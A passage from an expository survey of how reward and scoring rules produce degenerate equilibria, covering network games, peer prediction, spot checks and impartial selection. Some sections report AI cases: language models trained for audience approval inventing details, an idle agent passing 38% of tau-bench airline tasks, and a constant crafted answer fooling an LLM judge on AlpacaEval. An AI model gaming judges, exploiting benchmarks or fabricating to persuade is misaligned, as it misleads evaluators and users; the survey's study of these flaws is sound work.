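This loss of variety is not a degenerate equilibrium, because an agent that could remember its best action would often gain by leaving the crowd. The agents cannot do this because they follow a fixed rule and have no memory. Livan also assumes that an action's reward does not depend on how many agents choose it. That may be reasonable for a production technique that everyone in a company can use, but creators who copy a popular video have to share its audience. The simulation shows how imitation can remove variety when crowding does not reduce rewards, but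 it probably overstates the effect when crowding does.

Attempts to overtake the leader may also continue indefinitely. In an example from Madmon and colleagues, two publishers start with the same document at position 0, and the ideal answer to a query is at position 1. The search engine always ranks the document closer to the ideal answer first. A publisher's utility is its probability of ranking first, minus a penalty for moving away from its original document.

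Suppose moving to position $x$ subtracts $0.8x^2$ from a publisher's reward. If both publishers stay at 0, each gets 0.5. If one moves to 0.1, it ranks first for certain and gets $1 - 0.008 = 0.992$, but the other can then move to 0.2. If both reach 1, each gets $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$ and would rather return to 0. If one does, the other can retreat to 0.5 and still rank first, and the cycle starts again. There is no equilibrium without randomisation. If the amount subtracted is $0.4x^2$, however, both publishers can stay at 1, because each gets 0.1 there and would get no more than 0 by retreating. Their documents are then identical, but they are also exactly what the searcher wants.

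### Language models trained to win audiences

Competition for approval can also make content less truthful without making it empty or uniform. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

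For each task, a model wrote two messages from the same source. Twenty readers with different personalities, all simulated with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the message that most readers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They used 1,024 sources per task for training and another 1,024 for testing.

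GPT-4o checked the messages against their sources and flagged problems. These are the results for the version that also learned from comments:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages flagged for false or misleading claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
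| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in campaign messages also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. The models became less truthful despite instructions to stick to the facts.

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, so more than 95% of its posts still passed the check. Llama's posts became more accurate on the same task. The abstract also pairs a 4.9-point gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the gain was Llama's and the increases were Qwen's.

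To see how much the results depended on the audience, El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by traits such as age, education and income. The models again became more persuasive. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric increased on average, but disinformation in campaign messages did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. The gains in persuasion seem to carry over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

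The false claims in El and Zou's examples are specific. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case left out the material, while a trained model praised its soft silicone, which was not in the product description. A trained model also raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. These messages still depend on their sources, unlike those of a model that answers 1 to every problem. A few examples cannot rule out that the messages became more alike in style, but the training offered little reward for writing the same thing every time, since a pitch that ignored the product would probably have lost to one that described it.

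Unlike agents who rate each other, the simulated readers had nothing to gain from their choices, and the models could influence them only through what they wrote. But the readers saw only the competing messages, without the product description or news article, so they had no way to check an invented detail that made a message more attractive. El and Zou note that real users can draw on other knowledge and may punish fabrications, which could reduce the problem.

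## Doing nothing, linking to no one, linking to everyone

Creators who compete for an audience have to publish something. But many other popularity metrics depend only on how people treat an agent, so an agent may score well without doing anything. Links between web pages are a simple example.

Suppose ten people each have a web page and can link to any of the other nine. Each earns 1 for every link they receive and pays $c$ for every link they send, perhaps because a link takes time to maintain:

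$$u_i = (\text{links received by } i) - c \times (\text{links sent by } i)$$

Sending a link lowers the sender's payoff by $c$, whatever the others do. For any $c$ above zero, sending no links is a dominant strategy, so the empty network is the only equilibrium and everyone gets 0. If all ten linked to each other, each would get $9(1 - c)$, or 7.2 when $c$ is 0.2. But anyone who then removed their own links would get 9, so the complete network is not an equilibrium. As at the shared restaurant table, everyone ends up worse off by following their own interest.

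If people reliably return links, each link sent brings one back, for a net gain of $1 - c$, so everyone links to everyone as long as $c$ is below 1. If people return only a share $q$ of links, sending one is worthwhile when $q$ is greater than $c$. The same utility function can produce an empty network or a complete one, depending on how people respond to each other. The links don't help a reader find the good pages in either case, because every page has the same number of links.

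As with marks, repeated dealings can give people a reason to return links. Take two people who can renew or drop their links each round, with a probability $\delta$ that another round follows. If both keep linking, each expects a total of $(1-c)/(1-\delta)$. Someone who drops their link gets 1 in that round and, if the other person responds by never linking again, nothing afterwards. Keeping the link pays if

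$$\frac{1-c}{1-\delta} \geq 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \geq c$$

When $c$ is 0.2, a one-in-five chance of another round is enough. But the empty network is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, because a player who expects no links in return has no reason to send the first one.

### Paying for access

Links can also benefit the people who send them. Àlvarez, Blesa and colleagues (2015), in *Stars and Celebrities*, analyse games in which players buy links to stay close to others, especially to important ones. Each player $v$ has a weight $w_v$, a link costs $\alpha$, and both ends can use a link whoever paid for it. A player's cost is

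$$\alpha \times (\text{links bought}) + \text{total weight of players more than } \beta \text{ steps away}$$

The first case is where $\beta$ is at least 2. In an empty network, one link brings only one other player within reach. If $\alpha$ is at least as high as the largest weight, no link is worth buying and the empty network is an equilibrium. If $\alpha$ is lower, the empty network is not an equilibrium, but a star is, with the heaviest player at the centre and every other player buying a link to that player.

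A star can also survive at higher prices, because a link to its centre brings everybody within two steps. The empty network is the only equilibrium if two conditions hold: $\alpha$ is at least the largest weight, and for more than one player it exceeds the combined weight of all the others. With five players who each have a weight of 1, this gives:

| Price of a link | Is the empty network an equilibrium? | Is the star an equilibrium? | Each player's cost when the network is empty | Cost in the star |
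|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | Yes | 4 | 0 for the centre, 0.5 for the others |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 4 | 0 for the centre, 2 for the others |
| 4.5 | Yes, the only one | No | 4 | 0 for the centre, 4.5 for the others |

If each link costs 2, all five players would prefer the star to the empty network, but the first to buy a link would pay 2 to reach a weight of only 1. At a price of 4.5, the star would still reduce the total cost from 20 to 18, but only the centre would benefit, and the other four would each pay more than in the empty network.

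Àlvarez and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in these networks is either connected or completely empty. Suppose one player finds it worth buying a link to a second player, while a third player has no connection to either of them. The third player would gain even more from a link to the second, because it would reach everyone the first player reaches through their link, as well as the first player. The third player would therefore buy that link too, so the original network was not an equilibrium.

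If $\beta$ is 1, only direct links count, so players can decide on each link separately. The complete network is the only equilibrium when $\alpha$ is below the smallest weight, and the empty network is the only one when $\alpha$ is above the largest. If every weight is 1 and $\alpha$ is 1.5, a link would benefit its two players by 2 in total, but neither will build it because the builder would lose 1.5 and gain only 1.

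Complete and star networks also appear in a model of computers that store files for each other. Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), in *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*, give each computer a cost $l$ for every step that a file it requests has to travel and a cost $m$ for every link it maintains, along with costs for storing files and passing on other computers' requests. With $n$ computers, the complete network is the only equilibrium without randomisation if

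$$m < \frac{l}{n}$$

and a star is an equilibrium if $m$ is above $l/n$. A direct link typically saves one step on requests to one of the $n$ computers, which is worth $l/n$ on average. If $l$ is 10, links have to cost less than 0.1 to produce a complete network of 100 computers, and less than 0.01 for 1,000.

In the same paper, Christin and colleagues caution against treating such equilibria as forecasts. In a file-sharing system without incentives, the only equilibrium is for nobody to share, yet some users do. They suggest also looking at near-equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. In the example of the ten web pages, if a link costs 0.01, someone in the complete network earns 8.91 and would gain only 0.09 by deleting all nine of their links, which may not be worth the trouble. If a link costs 0.2, they would gain 1.8.

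### When one link is useless and many are valuable

Some people benefit from standing between others, as brokers do. Samoylenko, Aleja and colleagues (2023), in *Why are there six degrees of separation in a social network?*, use a reward of this kind to explain why short chains of acquaintances connect most people. The utility of agent $v$ is

$$\sum_{s,t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\, f(\ell_{st}) - c \times (\text{links paid for by } v)$$

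Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between agents $s$ and $t$, $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$, and $\ell_{st}$ is their length. The function $f$ gives less weight to longer paths.

In an empty network, an agent that links to $x$ others becomes the only intermediary for $x(x-1)/2$ pairs, each two steps apart. The average gain per link is therefore

$$\frac{f(2)(x-1)}{2} - c$$

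which is highest when the agent links to all $N - 1$ others. The empty network is an equilibrium if even this doesn't pay, that is, if $c > f(2)(N-2)/2$. Below that cost it is never an equilibrium.

Suppose there are 100 agents, a link costs 10 and $f(2)$ is 0.5. The cost is below the limit of 24.5, so the empty network is not an equilibrium. An agent that links to all 99 others gains about 1,436. But an agent loses 10 by adding one link and 105 by adding twenty, and needs at least 42 links to come out ahead. So agents who try one link at a time, and keep it only if it raises their payoff, would stay in the empty network. Even after showing that an empty outcome is not an equilibrium, a designer still needs to check whether agents can find the change that gets them out of it.

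The limit rises as the network grows, so for a fixed cost the empty network eventually stops being an equilibrium. Samoylenko and colleagues also prove that if the cost is low enough for the network's size, any equilibrium of a sufficiently large network has everyone within six steps of everyone else. The proof does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

### Links that need consent

So far one side could create a link alone, but friendships and partnerships need both sides to agree. The empty network is then always a Nash equilibrium, because no one can start a link alone. Researchers therefore often use *pairwise stability* instead. A network is pairwise stable if nobody wants to drop a link, and no two unlinked agents could add one that benefits at least one of them without hurting the other. If the links between the ten web pages needed consent, each would be worth $1 - c$ to both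 sides. The only pairwise stable network would be the complete network for $c$ below 1 and the empty network for $c$ above 1.

*Being Central on the Cheap* (Istrate and Bonchiş, 2022) applies this test to agents whose utility is their centrality minus a tiny penalty per link. Centrality scores measure how important a position in a network is, and there are many versions. If every new link raises an agent's centrality, then in the stable network every agent is linked to every other. If every new link lowers it, everyone stays isolated. Agents who maximise closeness, a score based on their distances to those they can already reach, gain from links within their own part of the network but not from links to outsiders. They can form several separate groups, with everyone in a group linked to everyone else in it.

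These results assume that agents always want more centrality. Istrate and Bonchiş also consider agents with a target, above which they gain nothing from more centrality. If every link raises centrality, any network can then be stable for some set of targets, because each agent's target can be set to the centrality it already has. Adding a link would then bring a cost and no benefit, while dropping one would lose more centrality than the tiny cost it saves. A prediction that everyone will link to everyone therefore depends on people wanting as many links as possible, but they may want only a limited number.

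### Small closed groups

A search engine can try to make links more informative by giving more weight to links from important pages, as Google's early search engine did with PageRank. PageRank models a web surfer who follows a random link on the current page with probability $\beta$ and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends on it.

Catalano, Castaldo and colleagues (2025), in *On a Network Centrality Maximization Game*, study a game in which each page chooses its links to maximise its own PageRank. Every page must place exactly $d$ links, so no page can choose to have none. The scores always add up to 1, so one page can gain only if others lose. A page's links affect its own score by changing how soon PageRank's random surfer comes back to it. The best links lead to the pages from which the surfer returns fastest.

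With one link per page, a page should link back to a page that links to it. Take four pages, A to D, that link in a circle, with $\beta$ at 0.85:

| Links | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B, B→C, C→D, D→A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A links back to D instead | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| C then links back to B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A gains a lot by linking back to D, since the surfer now moves back and forth between them. C can recover its loss by linking back to B. At the end, all four pages have the scores they started with, but a reader who follows links from A can no longer reach B or C. The scores also contain no information about quality, since they are all equal.

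Catalano and colleagues prove that with one link per page, every equilibrium consists of closed pairs like these, sometimes with a few extra pages that link to a member of a pair but receive no links. The surfer can reach these extra pages only by a random jump, so where they link doesn't affect their own scores.

When pages have more links, $d$ each, they still link only to their own neighbourhoods. As long as enough pages can reach it, a page links to ones from which the surfer can return to it in at most $d$ steps. If the surfer rarely jumps and the number of pages is a multiple of $d + 1$, the most persistent equilibria are isolated groups of $d + 1$ pages that all link to each other. If pages revise their links one at a time and rarely make mistakes, the network spends almost all its time in these equilibria. One hundred pages with four links each would split into twenty groups of five.

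With two links per page, pages can also reach an equilibrium by forming larger rings, in which each page exchanges links with two neighbours. Catalano and colleagues discuss an earlier version of the game in which pages could choose how many links to send, including none. In that version, a page does best by linking back to the pages that link to it, and the equilibria have a core of mutual links.

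The result depends on counting the paths that lead to a page. Balaji R, Wankhede and Tallapragada (2026), in *A Network Formation Game for Katz Centrality Maximization*, use a score that counts the paths leading out from an agent, as a measure of whom it can influence. Each agent has a budget $B_i$ below 1, which it can divide among links. If $w_{ij}$ is the amount that agent $i$ spends on its link to $j$, its centrality is

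$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}(1 + c_j)$$

Sending links now raises the sender's score directly, so nobody leaves any budget unspent and the empty network cannot be an equilibrium. When everyone may link to anyone, including themselves, all agents spend their whole budget on whoever has the largest budget, $B_{\max}$. If one agent is richest, the result is a star. Every agent then has a centrality of

$$c_i = \frac{B_i}{1 - B_{\max}}$$

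With budgets of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the scores are 4, 2.5 and 1. They are exactly proportional to the budgets, so someone who knows the budgets learns nothing from the scores. Balaji R and colleagues also show that an agent who improves its own score in this game never lowers anyone else's, whereas pages compete for PageRank. They cite a 2012 model by Tatko and Griffin in which agents pay for links and want high centrality relative to others. The stable networks in that model were complete networks and stars.

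People can also become more popular by changing groups instead of links. *Network, Popularity and Social Cohesion* (Liu and Wei, 2016) presents a game in which friendships are fixed and people choose which group to join. A person's popularity is the number of friends they have in the group divided by the size of the group, so someone on their own scores 0. A group holds together if no set of members would all be more popular in a group of their own.

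A group in which everyone is friends holds together. With ten people, each has a popularity of 9/10, and any smaller group would give them less. A star, in which one central person is friends with everyone and the others are friends only with that person, also holds together, although the others have little popularity. They would do better in a smaller group with the central person, who has no reason to join them because it would mean losing friends.

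In a group of ten people who each have two friends, everyone has a popularity of 2/10. Any two friends can do better by leaving together, which gives them 1/2 each. Liu and Wei prove that friends can gain by leaving whenever a group has more than twice as many members as its best-connected member has friends, except in a group of one. Adding a friendship can also give people a reason to leave. If one person in a group of five is friends with the other four, and those four aren't friends with each other, each of the four has a popularity of 1/5. If two of them become friends, their popularity rises to 2/5, but they can now get 1/2 by leaving together.

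### A perfect rate from one action, or none

The two friends who leave become more popular because their popularity scores now have a smaller denominator. Workers, sellers and programs can do something similar when their score is a rate, such as the share of their decisions that others approve or the share of their work that contains errors.

| Agent | Actions | Approved | Approval rate | Error rate |
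|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 96 | 96% | 4% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

A has done far more useful work than B but has a worse score by both measures. C has done nothing, so its rates have nothing to divide by and the metric's designer has to decide how to record them. A common shortcut is to enter 0, which puts C last for approval but first for errors. If the designer treats C as having a perfect record until it makes a mistake, C comes joint first by both measures.

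Rewards for being the best, or for making no errors, favour agents that do very little. An agent whose actions succeed 96% of the time has the same expected success rate however often it acts, but its chance of a perfect record after $n$ actions is $0.96^n$, which is 96% after one action, 66% after ten and less than 2% after 100. An agent that can choose its cases can improve its chances further by taking only the easiest one.

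The rule for ties matters too. Suppose ten such agents compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the agent with the highest approval rate. An agent that has never acted counts as perfect, and tied agents split the prize equally. If all ten do nothing, each gets 10. An agent that acts once has a 4% chance of spoiling its record and otherwise still shares the prize, so it expects 9.6. Doing nothing is therefore an equilibrium, even though the agents are good at their work and even if the work takes no effort.

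The designer might instead give inactive agents a score of 0. One agent could then win the whole prize by acting once, so everyone doing nothing is no longer an equilibrium. But after everyone has acted once, a second action only adds another chance of failure, so the new equilibrium is for everyone to act exactly once.

Breaking ties in favour of the agent with more actions has a larger effect. Even if inactive agents still count as perfect, an agent that acts once while the others do nothing expects 96. If the other nine each act $n$ times, an agent that acts $n + 1$ times wins whenever its record is perfect. Its chance of winning is then higher than the one in ten it would have by acting $n$ times, as long as $n + 1$ is no more than 56. The agents therefore cannot all settle on the same number of actions if that number is below 56. The approval rate is the same in all three contests, but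 the designer's rules for missing records and ties determine whether agents act never, once or dozens of times.

### Idle agents and constant answers on benchmarks

Benchmarks for AI systems usually fix the number of tasks, so a system cannot raise its success rate by attempting fewer of them. But it can still get credit for doing nothing on any tasks where inaction counts as success.

This occurred on tau-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The scoring program compares the airline's or shop's database at the end of a conversation with the correct final version, and for some tasks also checks the agent's replies for particular information. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a ticket that doesn't qualify. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but an agent that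 never replies also leaves it unchanged.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%). It scored higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model when the benchmark came out in 2024. An agent that scored 50% might have passed the same 19 tasks and only six that required it to do something.

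Subtracting 38 points from every score would not fix this, however, because an agent that tries to help may give a customer a forbidden refund and fail a task that the idle agent passes. Avoiding that mistake is a skill, and the benchmark was right to test it. But the scoring program could not distinguish an agent that understood the rules and refused from one that had not read the request.

Sierra has since released τ²-bench, a successor with fixes to the code, and recommends it over the original. A program that checks only the database cannot distinguish a refusal from silence, because the correct database is the same for both. It also has to check what the agent told the customer. Zhu and colleagues published a checklist to help designers find such problems. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a computer security benchmark, reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%. Designers can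 also run an idle agent on a benchmark before publishing it, which takes little effort.

A constant answer can also be designed to score well. Some leaderboards use a language model to judge whether a submitted answer is better than a reference answer. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same text in reply to every instruction on one of these, AlpacaEval 2.0, and won 86.5% of the comparisons after the leaderboard's usual adjustment for length. The text answered none of the instructions. The researchers had written it to confuse the judge about what it was comparing, whereas the models trained on majority votes arrived at their constant answers by trial and error.

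The result dates from 2024 and applies to the judges and instructions in use then. Arena-Hard-Auto, another leaderboard on which the method worked, has since moved to a second version with new questions and newer judge models. A newer judge may resist the old text but still be vulnerable to a different one. Checking for identical answers to unrelated questions would catch the original trick regardless of the judge's score, although a cheat could evade this check by varying the wording slightly.

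## Reward designs that remove or demote degenerate equilibria

Comparing a leaderboard entry's answers across unrelated questions reveals whether it gives the same reply to everything. A reward can include this comparison, so that agents get no credit for agreement that would have occurred whatever they saw. Other designs use some ground truth, ignore a candidate's own votes or pick winners partly at random. A few of these designs remove a degenerate equilibrium, but more often they leave it in place and reward it less than honesty.

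### Subtracting the agreement between unrelated tasks

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed multi-task scoring in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. As Shnayder and colleagues describe it, two agents each answer several similar questions, including at least one that both answer. The designer adds 1 to the score if their reports match on a shared question, and subtracts 1 if one agent's report on a second question matches the other agent's report on a third. The agents don't know in advance which questions will be used for which comparison.

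Suppose the clown in the candy experiment had used this rule over visits to several independent houses. Two honest children at the same house match with probability 0.63. At two different houses, each child independently has M&M's with probability 0.45 and gummy bears with probability 0.55, so they match with probability $0.45^2 + 0.55^2 = 0.505$. Honest children therefore expect

$$0.63 - 0.505 = 0.125$$

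per shared house. If both always claim M&M's, they match at the same house and at different houses alike, and earn $1 - 1 = 0$.

No other pair of strategies pays more than honesty here. To see why, take each pair of candies and subtract how often it occurs at two different houses from how often it occurs at the same house:

| | Other child has M&M's | Other child has gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| One child has M&M's | 0.265 − 0.2025 = 0.0625 | 0.185 − 0.2475 = −0.0625 |
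| One child has gummy bears | 0.185 − 0.2475 = −0.0625 | 0.365 − 0.3025 = 0.0625 |

A pair of strategies scores the sum of the cells in which the two claims match. Honest claims match only in the two positive cells, so they score more than constant claims, which match in all four cells and score zero. Every row and column also sums to zero, so if either child ignores the candy, both have an expected score of 0, whatever the other does.

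Two children who both report the opposite of what they have also earn 0.125. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that a truthful scheme cannot reward honesty more than such relabelling unless the designer knows something about how the signals are distributed. This is a minor problem in practice, because relabelling takes as much effort as honesty and everyone has to use the same code. A designer who knows that gummy bears are the more common candy could also decode the reports.

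Constant claims are still an equilibrium. A child whose partner always claims M&M's gets 0 whatever they claim, and saves effort by not looking. The designer can only make honesty earn more than constant claims. If the effort of looking is worth $c$ and the designer multiplies all payments by $K$, honest children earn $0.125K - c$, so $K$ must be more than $8c$.

With more than two possible answers, the simple rule can reward a different kind of misreporting. Suppose two graders form a low, medium or high impression of each essay, and the same subtraction gives these numbers:

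| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| Medium | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| High | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.15 |

Honest graders earn $0.06 + 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.24$. If both also report "low" for medium essays, their reward includes the two cells that combine low with medium, which raises it to 0.30.

Shnayder and colleagues' solution, the *correlated agreement* mechanism, counts two reports as a match whenever their cell is positive. A "low" and a "medium" now match, so honest graders earn 0.30 too. No strategy can earn more, because this total includes every positive cell and no negative one. Graders who merge the two grades still earn as much as honest ones in this example, but constant reports earn 0.

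Shnayder and colleagues examined how often this matters using 325,523 peer assessments of 104 assignment questions in online courses. The simple rule's guarantee held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Under correlated agreement, honesty scored strictly higher than merging in roughly half of the questions. The designer has to know which pairs of answers are positively correlated, or estimate this from the reports. The number of tasks that guarantees a good estimate grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

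All these guarantees assume that agents treat every task alike. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two agents who answer one question per round. Each earns 1 for matching the other's current report and loses 1 for matching the other's previous report. If both alternate between 0 and 1, always matching each other's current report and never the previous one, they earn the maximum of 1 per round without looking at the questions. Shnayder and colleagues prevent this by showing the tasks to each agent in a different random order.

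Feng and colleagues also consider agents who choose between honesty, reversal and the two constant reports based on the rewards each option would have earned so far. If the agents almost always pick an option once its rewards are far enough ahead, they end up either both honest or both reversing their reports. Early success with honesty makes them more honest, which makes honesty more rewarding. But no scheme that looks back only a fixed number of rounds can guarantee this outcome for every reasonable way of learning, since two agents can agree on a sequence of reports as soon as they know the rules.

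Multi-task scoring also needs several similar questions. For a single question, Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking agents for both an answer and a forecast of the others' answers. Their scheme pays each agent for individual agreement, but lowers everyone's pay when the group as a whole disagrees too little. Agents who know about a plan to collude earn more individually by using that knowledge, which reduces the group's total. Agents earn strictly more in the honest equilibrium than in any other equilibrium where they all use the same strategy, except those that only relabel the honest answers. The questionnaire is more demanding, since people have to estimate probabilities.

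### When agents agree on something irrelevant

Shuffling the questions hides their order but not their content. Suppose half of the houses in the candy game have a pumpkin outside, which has nothing to do with the candy. The children could all claim M&M's at houses with a pumpkin and gummy bears elsewhere. They would always match at the same house, and match half the time at different houses, so each would earn

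$$1 - 0.5 = 0.5$$

which is four times the honest score. These reports vary from house to house, so a search for constant answers would find nothing wrong.

In their paper on limited access to ground truth, Gao and colleagues prove that a large class of schemes has this weakness. These schemes compute rewards only from the agents' reports, work without knowing how the signals are distributed, and can handle any group of three or more agents. Gao and colleagues also assume that agents can observe at least two signals about each object, and that the scheme could elicit either signal if it were the only one.

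The proof uses an example in which students can observe two features of an essay, the quality of its argument and an irrelevant detail of its formatting, that follow the same statistical pattern. Judging the argument takes effort, while the formatting is visible at a glance. The scheme receives only the students' reports and cannot distinguish which feature they describe, so it rewards both equally. After subtracting the effort, every student is better off if they all report the formatting. For any scheme of this kind, there is therefore some setting in which all agents prefer an equilibrium that contains no useful information.

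A scheme may still work well in other settings, because, as Shnayder and colleagues point out, agents have no reason to switch to an unintended signal if the intended one earns more than any alternative could. Under multi-task scoring, a feature that everyone sees and that occurs with frequency $q$ earns $1 - q^2 - (1-q)^2 = 2q(1-q)$. This exceeds the honest 0.125 only if the feature occurs at between about 7% and 93% of houses. More accurate observations would raise the honest score, to 0.405 if each child could identify the house with 95% accuracy, but the pumpkin strategy would still earn more. Many essays also have plenty of visible features that occur about half the time.

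A designer who knows about the pumpkins can also correct for them by comparing houses with pumpkins only with each other, and houses without pumpkins only with each other. Children who follow the pumpkin then always match on both comparisons and earn 0, while honest children still earn 0.125. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to written reviews. One of its schemes rewards a review for how much it improves a language model's prediction of another review when the model already has a synopsis, such as a paper's abstract. This scheme penalised reviews written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more than a version without the correction did.

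*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) avoids the need for a list of irrelevant features by assuming that people who make an effort can predict what others would say without making one. A student who has read an essay carefully can guess the grade it would get from someone who only skimmed it, but not the other way round. Students report both judgements, so the scheme can treat them differently. The assumption seems reasonable for essays, but it gives the designer information that Gao and colleagues' theorem assumes is unavailable, so the scheme doesn't contradict the theorem.

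### Checking a few reports

Another way around the theorem is to compare some reports with ground truth. Gao and colleagues consider *trusted reports*, such as teaching assistants' grades, which may be noisy but must be unbiased. The designer checks each report with probability $p$ and pays according to its agreement with the trusted one. For unchecked reports, they can use peer prediction or pay a fixed amount.

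Gao and colleagues prove that a wide range of peer-prediction schemes do not reduce the number of checks, even though they use extra information. The pumpkin example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose looking at the candy costs 2.50, a trusted child sometimes visits the same house, and the designer applies multi-task scoring to the two reports and multiplies the payments by 100. When checked, an honest child then earns 12.50 on average, and a child who follows the pumpkin earns 0.

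With flat pay for unchecked reports, honesty pays if

$$12.5p > 2.5$$

so the designer has to check more than 20% of reports. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, because nobody's pay depends on the other children.

Now suppose the designer uses peer prediction for the unchecked reports. If all the children follow the pumpkin, each earns 50 when unchecked and 0 when checked. If all are honest, each earns 12.50 either way, or 10 after the cost of looking. With a share $p$ of reports checked, the children earn more by all being honest only if $50(1-p)$ is below 10, so the designer has to check more than 80% of reports. To stop the pumpkin strategy from being an equilibrium, the designer would have to check more than 84%. Peer prediction makes things worse here because it rewards the children for staying with the group, and the checks have to outweigh that reward.

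James Wright and others used checks in peer grading and gave students a fixed reward when their grading wasn't checked. Gao and colleagues report that this worked well over three years in a large class. They also describe a hierarchy by Luca de Alfaro and others, in which teaching assistants check only the top layer of students and each layer below is compared with the one above. If the top layer has good reason to be honest, so does the next, and so on down. This argument works only if students know which layer they are in.

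Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the general conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They point out that Gao and colleagues hold the payments for checked reports fixed. If the designer in the example multiplied those payments by ten, checking 2% of reports would be enough with flat pay. They also note that the theorem assumes effortless agreement pays more than honesty when nobody checks. The assumption holds if all lazy agents see the same irrelevant signal, but not if their guesses are independent.

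In Xu and colleagues' simulations, which had no shared irrelevant signal, several peer-prediction schemes motivated effort about as well as checking half of all reports. The schemes did worse when everyone made little effort, because the peers' reports were too noisy to compare with. Xu and colleagues also assumed that agents report honestly and are paid by the rank of their scores. They acknowledge that paying by rank can itself encourage misreporting, and that shared signals that take little effort to obtain are a serious problem in many real tasks. For example, people who label answers from language models can judge more easily whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

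Access to the truth does not help much if the reward formula is poor. *PROVE* (2026) studies language-model agents that accept or reject each other's work and earn 10 for a correct verdict. If a peer's work is correct with probability $p$, accepting it without evidence earns $10p$ on average, and rejecting it earns $10(1-p)$. When peers are right 90% of the time, blind acceptance earns 9, so an agent gains at most 1 from checking. A penalty for accepting harmful work helps only if it is large enough, and the required size grows without limit as peers become more reliable. The multi-task formula avoids this problem because an agent that accepts everything matches the trusted verdicts on unrelated work as often as on the work it is judging, and so earns 0.

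### Selection rules that ignore a candidate's own votes

Checks give agents a reason to examine the work they judge, but agents competing for a prize may also want to hide what they have seen. An impartial rule removes the motive to mark rivals down by keeping an agent's votes from affecting its own chance of selection.

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) examines how good an impartial selection rule can be. Each agent votes for any number of others, and the designer must select exactly $k$ agents with as many votes as possible. Picking the $k$ most popular agents is not impartial, because an agent's own votes can affect whether it is selected. For example, the actor Ashton Kutcher, who won a race to a million Twitter followers, could have improved his chances by following nobody.

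Alon and colleagues prove that every impartial rule without randomness will sometimes select only agents with no votes, even though another agent has some. This holds for any number of agents selected, short of all of them.

1. Suppose nobody votes. The rule has to leave someone out; call this agent C.
2. Now let A and B each choose whether to vote for C, while nobody casts any other votes. This gives four possible situations. In the three where C has at least one vote, C is the only agent with votes, so a reasonable rule must select C. C therefore gets a place in exactly three of the four situations.
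3. A's own vote cannot affect whether A gets a place. If A gets one when voting for C, A also gets one when not voting for C, as long as B does the same in both cases. The number of situations in which A gets a place is therefore even, and the same is true for B.
4. The total number of places is three plus two even numbers, which is odd. But four situations with two places each make eight.

In 2013, Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin found a related problem with awarding a single prize when each person nominates one colleague. Any impartial rule must sometimes either deny the prize to someone whom all the others nominated or give it to someone whom nobody nominated.

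Randomness makes much better rules possible. Alon and colleagues split the agents at random into groups and fill an equal share of the places from each group, counting only votes from outside it, so an agent's votes affect only the other groups. With two groups, the selected agents have on average at least a quarter as many votes as the best possible selection. The rule ignores about half the votes with two groups but only about a tenth with ten. However, more groups leave fewer places in each, which makes it more likely that some of the most popular agents will miss out because too many of them are in the same group. With the right number of groups, the loss shrinks towards zero as the total number of places grows.

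This protects only against agents who act alone. Alon and colleagues show that a rule safe from every coalition can hardly do better than choosing at random. With 100 agents and ten places, a random choice can fall short of the best selection by a factor of 10, and no coalition-proof rule can guarantee a factor below 9.9. Agents also have no reason to spend effort on their votes, just as under count utility.

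### Contests that reward honest forecasts

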